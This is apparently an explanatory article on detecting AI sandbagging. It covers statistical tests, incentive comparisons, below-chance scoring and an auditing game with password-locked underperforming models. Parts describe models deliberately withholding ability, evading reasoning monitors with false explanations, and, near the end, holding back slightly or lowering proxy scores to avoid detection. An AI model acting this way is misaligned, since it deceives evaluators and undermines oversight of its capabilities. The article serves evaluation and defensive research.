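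Tools seem to explain only a little of the gap. The software bug forced 14 resets in one run and 5 in the other, with no matching difference in quality. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same faults returned. The new agent did find a real-world dataset, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. Effort settings mattered more, since earlier trial runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning had produced much worse papers.

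Silent refusal does not fit either. The agents exceeded the page limit and one never used a paid review available to it, but Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to the agents losing track of instructions over a long project. Refusal or restriction would be a more serious possibility for Claude Fable 5, which the researchers could not test properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. An evaluator who did not know about that limit could easily mistake its effects for withholding.

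The graders had a high standard and preferred methods of their own, and they knew that AI had written the papers. Conference judgements are also noisy. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A narrow rejection would have meant little, but these were clear rejections by confident experts, and the agents' own reviews agreed.

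Nothing in the study suggests withholding, although Kirgis and colleagues did not design it to test for that. The paper on the personality question, which is more directly relevant to AI safety, received the higher score. A model trying to hinder safety research should have produced the opposite result, but two papers are far too few to rule out withholding.

Several causes can act at once, and probably did here, so a single observation rarely shows which ones produced the gap. The table shows what to expect if each cause acts alone. The row for withholding is based on a model whose motive is to make safety research go badly, and a model with another motive could behave differently.

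| Explanation | Same task without the safety label | Direct question about flaws and omissions | Better prompt or tools | Same judges mark people with similar test scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too little good training | No change | Few useful additions | Small improvement | People do better |
| Reward for looking good | No change | Model often admits them | Partial improvement on every subject | People do better, especially under a thorough check |
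| Unsuitable prompt or tools | No change | Model may name flaws it had no means to fix | Gap closes on every subject | People with suitable tools do better |
| Part left out silently | Improvement if the label triggered caution | Model names the missing part and supplies it once permitted | Little change unless the prompt gives permission | People include the missing part |
| Stricter judges | No change | Few useful additions | Little change | People fall short by a similar amount |
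| Withholding aimed at safety research | Improvement | Denial or partial admission | Little change, unless pressure works | People do better |

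## How large must a gap be to count as evidence?

Suppose an evaluator has looked for innocent causes and still can't explain why the model reviews proposals so much worse than it does statistics. How suspicious they should be depends on how often an honest model would show such a gap and how often a withholding model would. Statisticians combine the two in a *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = probability of the gap if the model is withholding / probability of the gap if it is not

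A ratio of 1 means that the gap is no evidence either way. Any other ratio changes the odds that the model is withholding, by a rule known as Bayes' theorem:

odds after seeing the gap = odds before × likelihood ratio

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The model scores 2.0 standard deviations above average on statistics, and statistics scores correlate with review quality at r = 0.8, so its predicted review score is 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6. Experts rate its reviews at 0.4, which is 1.2 below the prediction.

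Honest models also miss their predictions. With r at 0.8, their real scores have a residual spread of 0.6 around the prediction, and the experts' ratings add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Independent errors combine through their squares:

total spread = √(0.6² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.67

The shortfall is therefore 1.2 / 0.67, or about 1.79 spreads. The evaluator must also guess how a withholding model would score. Suppose withholding lowers the score by 1.5 on average, with the same spread. Such a model would average 0.1, and the observed score of 0.4 is only 0.45 spreads above that.

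If scores follow a bell curve, the height of the curve at a distance of z spreads from its centre is proportional to e^(−z²/2). Comparing the two heights gives the ratio:

- honest model: e^(−1.79²/2) ≈ 0.20
- withholding model: e^(−0.45²/2) ≈ 0.90
- likelihood ratio: 0.90 / 0.20 ≈ 4.5

Suppose the evaluator initially put the chance of withholding at 2 percent, or odds of 2 to 98 (about 0.020). Multiplying those odds by 4.5 gives about 0.092, or a probability of about 8 percent.

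An honest model would fall this far short only 3.7 percent of the time, so the gap would pass the 5 percent threshold that many scientists use for statistical significance. The model is still probably honest, because withholding is rare and the threshold doesn't account for that. The shortfall would have to be about 1.9 for the probability of withholding to reach 50 percent. For example, a model that is better at statistics than about 98 percent of its peers would have to write slightly worse reviews than average.

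### How the assumptions change the result

The table varies the example, keeping the shortfall at 1.2 and the prior probability at 2 percent.

| Assumptions | Total spread | Likelihood ratio | Probability of withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0.8 | 0.67 | 4.5 | 8% |
| r = 0.95 | 0.43 | 37 | 43% |
| r = 0.8, with a 40% chance of an innocent cause that costs 1.2 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 3% |
| r = 0.95, with the same innocent cause | 0.43 | 1.9 | 4% |

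When r rises to 0.95, the residual spread falls to 0.31 and the total spread to 0.43. The same shortfall is then 2.77 spreads below what an honest model should score, and the height of the honest curve drops to 0.02. The withholding curve has a height of 0.79, and the ratio of the two heights, calculated before rounding, is about 37.

In the third row, the evaluator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that something innocent, such as a lack of training in reviewing, would by itself lower an honest model's score by 1.2. If so, the observed score is exactly what an honest model should get, so the curve is at its full height of 1. The honest height becomes 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52, and the ratio is 0.90 / 0.52, or about 1.7. Even this ratio is generous, because it assumes the innocent cause never affects a withholding model. If it affects both kinds of model equally often, the ratio is about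 1.1.

A higher correlation is very useful if the evaluator has excluded the innocent causes, but helps little otherwise. In the last row, raising r to 0.95 increases the ratio only from 1.7 to 1.9. An evaluator with limited time should therefore usually investigate the most plausible innocent cause before trying to improve the estimate of r.

The figure of 1.5 for how much withholding lowers performance is also a guess, since nobody knows how much a withholding model would hold back. If the true figure were 3, the ratio in the first row would be 0.14, and the gap would be evidence *against* withholding because it is too small. No figure could raise that ratio above 5. An evaluator should choose a figure before seeing the reviews, or they may pick the one that best fits their suspicion.

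The prior matters just as much. Someone who started at 10 percent instead of 2 percent would end at about 33 percent on the same evidence. So two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model is worth investigating.

### Looking at many tasks

An evaluator rarely compares only one pair of tasks. They may look at proposal reviews, literature summaries, experiment designs and many other kinds of work, and then investigate whichever has the largest gap. Suppose the model is honest, the evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is

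1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the threshold for each is 0.25 percent, which keeps the chance of any false alarm just under 5 percent. In the invented example with r = 0.8, a shortfall of 1.10 would be significant in a single comparison, but with 20 comparisons it would have to reach 1.88. The correction makes false alarms about honest models less likely, but it also makes real withholding easier to miss.

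In practice, comparisons are rarely independent. If the evaluator predicts all 20 scores from one statistics test and the model was lucky on that test, every prediction will be too high and many gaps will appear together. Those gaps would look like separate pieces of evidence, but they would all come from the same overestimate of the model's ability.

The evaluator can avoid most of this problem by naming the suspicious task in advance. If they predict from a suspected motive that the model will do badly only at reviewing safety proposals, they need just one comparison.

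### The same task under different incentives

An evaluator can remove much of the uncertainty by comparing the model's scores on two versions of the same task that differ only in the stated consequences of the score. In one version, the evaluator might warn that the developers will remove an ability if the model does too well, and in the other, that they will remove it if the model does badly. An honest model should do about equally well in both. A model that acts to keep the ability has a reason to do worse in the first.

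Meinke and colleagues used arithmetic questions for this kind of test in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). Cacioli's *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that they found some leading models schemed spontaneously, including by underperforming. Arithmetic suits the method because the answers are easy to check and a capable model should rarely get them wrong.

The advantage over comparing different tasks is that the evaluator no longer has to estimate transfer. The difficulty of the task, the model's training and the strictness of the judges are the same in both versions, so none of them can explain a gap. In the invented example, the residual spread of 0.6 disappears, leaving only the noise in two sets of ratings:

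√(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42

If reviews written under one incentive scored 1.2 lower than reviews written under the other, the ratio would be about 43 instead of 4.5, and the probability of withholding would rise from 2 to about 46 percent. The evaluator could reduce the remaining noise by collecting more reviews. Adding more statistics questions would barely reduce the residual spread of 0.6, because most of it comes from real differences between the two abilities.

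Researchers can also use this method on work that nobody can check. Experts who overrate a confident style will probably overrate it in both sets of reviews, so much of their error cancels out. But the error doesn't cancel out if the incentive changes the style. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), researchers gave the model GPT-OSS-20B identical mathematics problems while praising either caution or confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 12.5 to 16.7 percent of its answers when they praised caution and in 4.2 percent when they praised confidence. Expert reviewers might well mistake such a difference in tone for a difference in quality.

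The same experiment shows how easily a small sample can mislead. With reasoning set to high, the model's accuracy was 79.2 percent under praise for caution and 66.7 percent under praise for confidence. Each figure comes from 24 runs, so the gap is only three answers. With reasoning set to medium, there was no gap.

To know what size of gap is suspicious, the evaluator also needs to know how much honest models' scores vary when incentives change. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) provide something close to a baseline in *Artificial Effort*. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Some prompts offered $0.50 per correct answer, some said there was no pay, and a control prompt did not mention money. Average accuracy stayed between 68.1 and 68.6 percent across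 all five prompt versions.

Individual results varied more. Each model attempted each task 20 times per prompt, and promising money usually changed the accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points, or two of the 20 answers. The promise often improved a model's accuracy on one task and reduced it on another, with no visible pattern. There were 184 combinations of model and task, so an evaluator who looked only at the largest drops could easily have mistaken noise for evidence that an honest model was withholding ability.

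Belotti and colleagues conclude that a model always exerts the maximum effort its design allows. That goes further than their experiment supports, because they only offered rewards for doing well, and a promise of money may not influence a model. A penalty for doing well could have a different effect.

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty on a model organism. They instructed Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, to pursue a goal and conceal it, and then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note. The note described the questions as part of a test for dangerous capabilities, in which a high score would be taken as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model withheld its ability on 43 percent of the questions with the note and on none of the questions without it.

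The model often suspected that the note was false, and when it did, it usually answered honestly. Haroen and colleagues then fine-tuned it on invented documents that made the penalty more believable. Withholding rose to 96 percent with the note and stayed at zero without it. The result without the note is an important control because this kind of fine-tuning can damage a model's reasoning, and general damage would probably have affected those answers too.

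A comparison under changed incentives can therefore miss withholding when the model does not believe the evaluator or has a motive unrelated to the stated penalty. For example, a model sabotaging safety research may write equally weak reviews whatever it is told about losing an ability. Haroen and colleagues treat the gap they measure as a lower bound and say that finding no gap does not rule out withholding.

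The researchers placed 13 openly available models in tests that offered a reason to misbehave, and found none that reliably hid its behaviour because it thought someone was watching. They therefore had to build a model organism. The lack of a natural example supports starting from a low prior, at least for models of this kind.

A note about a penalty also tells the model that it is being tested, and models may behave differently when they think they are being evaluated. Haroen and colleagues cite several studies on this point, including Schoen and colleagues' *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The comparison version should therefore carry a note of the same length and tone with the opposite consequence. If the note describes the task as dangerous, caution could also explain a gap, as it could in OpenAI's paired tests of GPT-6 Astra.

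### Scores worse than guessing

Psychologists can test for feigned impairment without a proxy task or a second set of incentives. Suppose a person claims to have lost all memory of an event. The examiner asks 100 questions about it, each with one right and one wrong answer. Someone who remembers nothing will guess and get about 50 right. If the person gets only 35 right, they probably know many of the answers and are avoiding them, because guessing would produce a score that low less than 0.2 percent of the time.

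The calculation uses the binomial distribution, which Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, recommend over simply dividing 1 by the number of options. For n questions and a probability p of guessing each one correctly, the chance of k or fewer right answers is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n.

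*A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) describes scores below chance as the best indicator of malingering (faking or exaggerating an illness). Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, argue for loosening the threshold from 5 percent to 20 for Social Security claimants. That would be risky for an evaluator who runs many tests, since even if no one is faking, 20 comparisons at that threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 99 percent of the time.

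*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the test catches 40 to 60 percent of people who are faking and clears about 95 percent of people with a real impairment. At the middle of that range, a failed test has a likelihood ratio of about 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, which would raise a 2 percent prior probability of faking to about 17 percent.

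Most fakers who escape detection have guessed how the test works. About 40 percent of people asked to fake an impairment choose wrong answers, but 45 to 50 percent mix right and wrong ones so that their score looks like chance. Orthey and colleagues tried to catch this second group by asking 73 people to fake red–green colour blindness. For about half of them, the researchers made the colours fainter on some questions, which should make no difference to someone who really can't tell red from green. In 27.8 percent of this half, the pattern of right and wrong answers varied with how faint the colours were, compared with 5 percent of simulated honest guessers.

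Cacioli applied the basic test to three small language models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. He told them to underperform deliberately and gave them 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would give 10 percent. He divided a 1 percent significance threshold among the 12 combinations of model and subject. None scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6 percent.

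Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answers as before. Llama followed it, but by favouring certain letters instead of avoiding correct answers, choosing E 31.8 percent of the time and F 26.1 percent. On physics questions where the right answer was E, it scored about 33 percentage points higher than it did at full effort.

The order of the options might have produced this pattern. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by rotating the options on 2,000 questions. Told to underperform, Llama chose E on 51.2 percent of the original questions and 49.9 percent of the rotated ones, although the content of option E had changed. The test Cacioli specified in advance was ambiguous, because the model kept the same letter on only 37.3 percent of individual questions and he had required 50 percent.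 But the overall preference for E was clear, and an evaluator could look for such a preference even when a score is above chance. Cacioli saw it in only one model and does not know how often honest models would show it under pressure.

Two of the three models could avoid right answers when the instruction was more precise. When Cacioli told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, Llama still did not score below chance, but Phi did in every subject and Qwen did in three of the four. Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4 percent. Scores below chance also occur without such an instruction. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) gave models multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a warning that they would lose the ability if they scored high. A simple warning changed little, but under much stronger pressure GPT-4o-mini scored 4.0 percent and Llama-3.3-70B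 scored 8.3 percent, both below the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten options. Such a score shows that a model has used knowledge of the right answers to avoid them, but not whether it was protecting a goal or doing what it thought it was being asked to do.

The test does not work for proposal reviews because they have no chance level of performance. A reviewer who knows nothing about research might write almost anything, and nobody can calculate how bad that text should be. The worst possible review misses every flaw, as an ignorant reviewer would.

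Asking the model which of two finished studies worked would test part of reviewing as a forced choice. Random guessing would be right in about 50 of 100 pairs, so a score of only 35 would be strong evidence that the model had more ability than it was showing. But this tests only a task whose answers can be checked, and it would not catch a model that guessed at random.

### A test on a series of scores

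*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) presents a likelihood-ratio test for withholding, built by calculating exactly how a rational agent would withhold. In each of 50 rounds of a safety evaluation, a simulated agent chooses one of five actions and receives a score from 0 to 90, where higher means more dangerous. The agent's objective favors high scores, but if its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. If it stays under the limit, it can act freely for a further period.

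The agent's best strategy is to hold back. Its favourite action averages 78.4 points and its weakest 2.4, and the closer its total gets to the limit, the more it benefits from choosing weaker actions. Dyer and colleagues compare this strategy with that of an incompetent agent that always takes the weakest action. For a series of scores r, they calculate

f₁(r) / f₀(r)

where f₁ is the probability of the series if the agent is incompetent and f₀ is its probability if the agent is withholding. The test assumes withholding unless the ratio is high enough to reject it. This reverses the usual presumption of honesty, which makes sense if wrongly clearing a dangerous agent is the worse mistake.

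Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 series each for withholding and incompetent agents. With a lenient limit of 500 points, the test separated the two almost perfectly, even when the agent expected a very long period of freedom afterwards. With a strict limit of 100 points, the test became almost useless once the agent expected 100 free rounds. Under a strict limit, a withholding agent has to behave like an incompetent one nearly all the time, so their scores look the same. The researchers suggest keeping an agent from learning how strict the limit is or how long it could act freely afterwards.

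The calculation requires the probability of every score under both explanations. Dyer and colleagues set those probabilities themselves in the simulation, but an evaluator of a real model would have to guess them, just as the penalty of 1.5 for withholding was a guess in the invented example. The comparison also includes only one kind of incompetence, and an agent of middling ability would fit neither explanation. Cacioli notes that nobody has yet tested the method empirically. Dyer and colleagues expect that an advanced agent might recognise the test and withhold in a less predictable way.

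## Have auditors caught models known to underperform?

Dyer and colleagues knew which simulated agents were withholding ability because they had written the agents' strategies. Researchers can get similar certainty with real language models by running an auditing game, in which one team trains some models to underperform and a second team tries to identify them. Taylor, Black and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran such a game and described it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025.

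Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, prompted language models to underperform specifically on tests for dangerous capabilities. They also showed that models could aim for a target score and approximate a less capable system. This makes comparing scores across tasks a less reliable way to detect withheld ability, since a model that can control its scores can keep them consistent with each other.

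### The rules

The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed. Like the password-locked models in earlier experiments, these two performed normally when given a hidden password. The three honest models had to score no more than five percentage points below the ordinary models they came from. The red team also tried to tempt the auditors into false accusations by giving some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that did not affect their scores.

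The auditors received the five models and their scores on reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. For comparison, they had one weak model they knew to be honest, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The rules did not let them compare the five models with each other, because a real evaluator may have only one model to test.

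In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to give each underperforming model at least a 90 percent probability of underperforming and each honest model no more than 50 percent. They began the second phase without knowing their first-phase results.

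### A mismatch that pointed the right way

The researchers first held an easier trial game with five other models and 40 person-hours. One model, Tarun, underperformed only at programming. The auditors noticed that it beat the trusted model by about 30 percentage points on hacking exercises but did only about as well at programming. This comparison, which is the same kind an evaluator would make between statistics and proposal reviews, correctly identified the task. With the password, Tarun's programming score rose from 41 to 54 percent.

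Tarun had learned from a model that was instructed to write flawed code. The auditors' main evidence against Tarun was that some of its mistakes looked deliberate, such as leaving the last row off a table. They put the probability that it was underperforming at 91 percent. They put the probability at only 49 percent for Beren, which underperformed on many tasks by imitating the real mistakes of weaker models.

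Davor, an honest model in the trial, also had an uneven profile. It scored 45 percent at programming but only 27 percent on hacking exercises, partly because it kept leaving out a closing bracket when it submitted an answer. Two other honest models each scored about the same on both tasks. Davor's 18-point gap was larger than Tarun's 12-point gap in the opposite direction, so the auditors could not have identified the withholding model from the size of the gap. They attributed Davor's gap to a harmless quirk and put the chance that it was withholding ability at 30 percent.

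### The model with an ordinary profile

For the main game, the red team expected that better scores on similar tasks might expose a model that was underperforming on one kind of task, so they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Cedar, to imitate the trusted 8-billion-parameter model on almost everything. The table shows Cedar's scores in percent.

| Task | Trusted weak model | Cedar | Cedar with password |
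| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning puzzles | 61 | 75 | 90 |
| Programming | 39 | 44 | 48 |
| Science questions | 30 | 37 | 45 |
| Hacking exercises | 21 | 31 | 58 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 97 | 59 | 96 |

On four of the five tasks, Cedar looked like a somewhat better version of the trusted model. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where the auditors put the probability of underperformance at only 20 percent. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, and in their report they called it "the only model that should be deployed".

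The other underperforming model, Oak, held back only on hacking exercises, which the red team hoped would leave fewer places to catch it. Oak beat the trusted model by 14 to 19 points on reasoning, programming and science but by only 7 points on hacking exercises, which hinted at the right task. After a change of prompt raised Oak's score on these exercises by 8 points, the auditors gave a 75 percent probability that it was underperforming on them. They were right that Oak was underperforming, but partly for the wrong reason, because they also gave a 92 percent probability that it was doing so on the reasoning puzzles, where it was not.

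The next table shows the overall probability of underperformance that the auditors gave each model.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
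| Yew | Honest, looked much larger than it was | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors were right only about Oak. If they had declared every model honest, they would have been right about three of the five.

According to Cacioli, methods based on accuracy failed because the models imitated the performance profiles of weaker models. This explanation fits Cedar better than Oak. Cedar also withheld ability on the tasks that an evaluator would have used as proxies, so there was little shortfall to find.

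The results also give a rough likelihood ratio. If a probability of at least 90 percent counts as an accusation, the auditors accused two of the four underperforming models and three of the six honest ones across the trial and the first phase. Both rates are 50 percent, so the ratio is 1 and the accusations carried no information. Ten models are far too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers also suspect that the auditors exaggerated their probabilities, because the rules required at least 90 percent for a win.

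### Why honest models looked guilty

The red team chose tic-tac-toe because the small trusted model was surprisingly good at it. That model won or drew 97 percent of its games, while the much larger Mistral-Large won or drew only 4 percent. Maple, which the red team had made from Mistral-Large, scored 5 percent, and Baobab scored 28 percent. Auditors who expected a larger model to do at least as well as a smaller one had good reason to be suspicious. They put the probability of underperformance on this task at 90 percent for Maple and 80 percent for Baobab.

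Model family explains these scores better than size. Both ordinary Llama models in the game scored at least 97 percent, and both Mistral models scored below 20 percent. The auditors couldn't see this pattern because they had only one trusted model for comparison.

In a further test, the auditors showed Maple a transcript of a successful game. Its score rose to 48 percent, which they took as strong evidence of withheld ability. But the transcript also showed Maple how to use the game's software correctly, and because the opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, Maple could win by copying the example.

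Yew's size misled the auditors. The red team had built it by adding 300 layers to the trusted model that passed information along unchanged. The extra layers increased its parameter count to 73 billion and made it about three times slower than a normal 70-billion-parameter model, but didn't make it more capable. The auditors expected more from such a large model and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. Noticing that its answers closely matched the trusted model's might not have ruled out underperformance either, because an underperforming model could be imitating the trusted model, as Cedar was.

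An AI agent that the auditors used to search transcripts noted that Baobab had answered 49.9 percent of the science questions correctly, and suggested that the model might have aimed for a score that was neither too weak nor too strong. Van der Weij and colleagues had shown that models can aim for a score, so this was possible, but the same argument could be made about almost any score. In the researchers' own measurements, Baobab did better on these questions than the model it came from, scoring 55 percent compared with 42 percent.

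The auditors relied heavily on prompts to separate honest models from those withholding ability. They tried 16, including prayers and psalms, reasoning that irrelevant text should not help a model that was already doing its best. Yet honest models often improved as much as the underperforming ones. After the game, the researchers analysed the results and found no significant difference between tasks on which a model withheld ability and tasks on which it did not.

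The most promising evidence against Cedar came from probes, simple classifiers that the auditors trained to detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tasks. But the auditors did not trust the method enough to act on it, and Baobab's harmless double negatives also triggered the probes.

### What one good example could do

In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned models on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from the suspect task. They repeated the training many times and kept the version that scored highest on the full task. They concluded from Cedar's large gains that it was underperforming. They also reduced their suspicion of Maple to 49 percent, just low enough to count as correct, and finished with correct judgments on two of the five models.

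The auditors ran out of time to train any model on hacking exercises or tic-tac-toe, or to train Yew at all, and the researchers did this afterwards. The table combines both sets of results, in percent. The amount withheld was measured using the password.

| Model and task | Before | After one example | Points withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75 | 92 | 15 |
| Cedar, science questions | 37 | 54 | 8 |
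| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31 | 59 | 27 |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28 | 64 | 13 |
| Baobab, science questions | 55 | 65 | 0 |
| Trusted model, reasoning puzzles | 61 | 71 | 0 |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | 28 | 98 | 0 |
| Maple, tic-tac-toe | 5 | 59 | 0 |

A single example restored full performance in both underperforming models. It was a less reliable way to identify them, because honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, which kept the auditors' suspicion of its performance on them at 90 percent. The gains also overstated how much ability a model had withheld. Oak gained 36 points on hacking exercises, although the password raised its score by only 13.

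Excluding tic-tac-toe, however, the gains separate the two groups fairly well in hindsight. No honest model gained more than 10 points on any other task, while the underperforming models gained at least 17 wherever they had withheld 8 or more. The auditors could not have known where to draw that line, but Taylor and colleagues think this training might have been enough to win if the auditors had had more time and other methods had not already misled them.

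They recommend that developers train models this way before testing them for dangerous capabilities, whether or not they suspect withholding. Removing underperformance may be easier than proving it was deliberate, and the same training also helps honest models whose prompts have not brought out their full ability.

### Training on a different task

When no reliable example of good work exists, as with proposal reviews, an evaluator might train the model on a related task and hope that its full ability returns on both. The auditors tried this with Cedar and Oak. Training Cedar on one science transcript raised its score by 17 points on hacking exercises and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. Training Oak on reasoning or programming did not improve its performance on hacking exercises.

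Cedar had been withholding on the science questions too, so training on them weakened a habit that also affected the other tasks. Oak was already using its ability on reasoning and programming, so there was nothing to correct. The auditors took the lack of improvement as a sign of honesty and lowered their overall suspicion from 93 to 49 percent, which led them to the wrong verdict on Oak.

Someone assessing proposal reviews could easily make the same mistake. If a model does its best at statistics but withholds ability when it reviews safety proposals, it resembles Oak. More training on statistics probably won't improve its reviews, and that lack of improvement won't show that the reviews are its best work. Its statistics scores can still help predict how well it can review, but training on statistics won't reliably bring out that performance.

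An improvement on one task after training on another wouldn't prove that a model had been withholding ability either, since it can be ordinary learning. Training the honest trusted model on one programming example raised its score on reasoning puzzles by about 10 points, as much as training on the puzzles themselves did.

Comparing performance across tasks and training on a related task have opposite weaknesses. Cedar withheld ability so broadly that its performance profile revealed little, but training it on one task could expose withholding on others. Training on other tasks missed Oak's much narrower withholding, but its profile dipped where it was withholding. A model that withholds ability only on uncheckable work is more like Oak, so the evaluator has to rely on the profile, where a dip can have causes other than withholding.

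### Adding noise to the model

Noise injection does not require a correct example. Tice and colleagues (2024) added small random changes to models' weights, the numbers that determine how they process text. Such damage should rarely help a model that is already doing its best. In a withholding model, it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability. The size of the effect is

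improvement ratio = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

A ratio clearly above 1 suggests that the model could do better.

After the auditing game, the researchers tested a version of the method on Cedar and Oak, with less encouraging results. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well, so a score of 50 percent would rise to about 55 percent in the first case and 52 percent in the second. In earlier tests, ratios had been about 2 for models given simple instructions to underperform. The difference between 1.09 and 1.04 was statistically significant but inconsistent across tasks, and Cedar often improved even when the password had already unlocked its ability.

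Choosing the highest score from many attempts also tends to push the ratio above 1, even if the noise has no effect. The researchers needed many runs to estimate the ratio, which is expensive for long tasks. Fabien Roger's *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (2025) describes noise as "surprisingly ineffective" in an experiment with a password-locked mathematics model, though he suspects that better algorithms could do much better.

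The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack, and a way to tell whether adding noise has improved the answers. For proposal reviews, experts would have to compare reviews written at many noise levels, and their judgements are uncertain.

### How far the results apply

The game tested a cruder form of profile comparison than a well-resourced evaluator could use. With scores from many similar models, the auditors could have estimated how closely tic-tac-toe scores follow general ability and how much honest models vary. They might then have ignored Maple's terrible score. They would still have needed another way to catch Cedar, whose profile resembled a weaker model's because the red team had trained it to imitate one.

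The underperforming models may also have been unusually hard to catch because the red team trained the behaviour into them directly, so they did not have to work out when or how to hold back. A model that reached this strategy on its own would probably need to reason about it, and that reasoning might be visible, though it could also be misleading. Cacioli describes a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which leading models evaded monitors of their written reasoning 16 to 36 percent of the time by inventing false explanations. But real withholding could be harder to deal with than Cedar's, since a model with a goal to protect might resist the training that restored Cedar's performance.

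Taylor and colleagues also doubt that their underperforming models differed enough from honest ones. A password-locked model does better under one particular condition, as does an honest model with a bad prompt. Cedar and Oak probably had little or no understanding of themselves as deliberately underperforming, which may have made questioning them less useful. Both came from the same original model, and only one team of auditors took part, so the results can show weaknesses in a method but not how often it would fail.

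Every task in the game had a clear correct answer, which is the most important limit on applying the results to judging proposal reviews. The auditors knew each model's scores exactly and still accused all three honest models in the first phase. On open-ended research, they would not have had reliable scores. Taylor and colleagues expect withholding to be harder to detect there, and leave that test to future work.

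## What if the model can tell which tasks are checked?

A model that knows which of its work people will grade may be easier to catch. If it does its best on statistics problems and holds back on proposal reviews, it creates the gap that an evaluator is looking for. Cedar, which fooled the auditors by holding back on almost everything, left a much smaller gap. An evaluator might therefore prefer a model that can recognise checked tasks. But recognition can still defeat the comparison, for several reasons.

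### Why the gap may not give the model away

A model could do harm by holding back only slightly, and this would be hard to detect. In the invented example, the evaluator predicts a review score of 1.6, and honest models' ratings have a spread of 0.67 around the prediction. If the model holds back just enough to score 1.0, its reviews are better than about 84 percent of its peers' instead of about 95 percent, which could deprive a safety team of a lot of useful criticism. Yet about 19 percent of honest models would fall at least that far short of the prediction. Even if the evaluator knew that withholding lowers scores by 0.6 on average, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.5, which would raise the estimated probability of withholding from 2 percent to 3 percent.

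The model can also do worse on the proxy tasks that most resemble reviewing, such as forecasting the results of experiments. Suppose it could score 2.0 on the forecasts but scores 1.2. If forecasts correlate with reviewing at 0.8, the predicted review score drops from 1.6 to about 1.0. Reviews that score 1.0 then show no shortfall. The model's mathematics scores can stay high, because an evaluator with a closer proxy will give mathematics less weight.

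If a model does perform better on checkable tasks than on other tasks, it may be withholding ability, but an honest model that developers trained mainly on checkable work would show the same gap. An evaluator who is almost certain that such training caused the gap learns almost nothing from it.

The most serious problem is that researchers estimate transfer from correlations between tasks they have graded, and models can often tell that such tasks are tests. The correlations therefore show how well one test score predicts another. If a model behaves differently when it expects no grade, more data from graded tasks won't reveal the difference. Even if the correlation is 0.8 for every pair of benchmarks, that figure could be badly wrong for reviews that the model thinks nobody can judge.

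### What holding back costs the model

The usual reply is that if developers train the model on proxy tasks, the training will penalize it for doing badly on them. To keep doing badly, the model would have to resist the training by exploration hacking, which good demonstrations can defeat. An evaluator could ask the developers to train the model on the closest proxies before using them to test it. This makes the proxy scores more trustworthy, although it may also raise them without improving the reviews.

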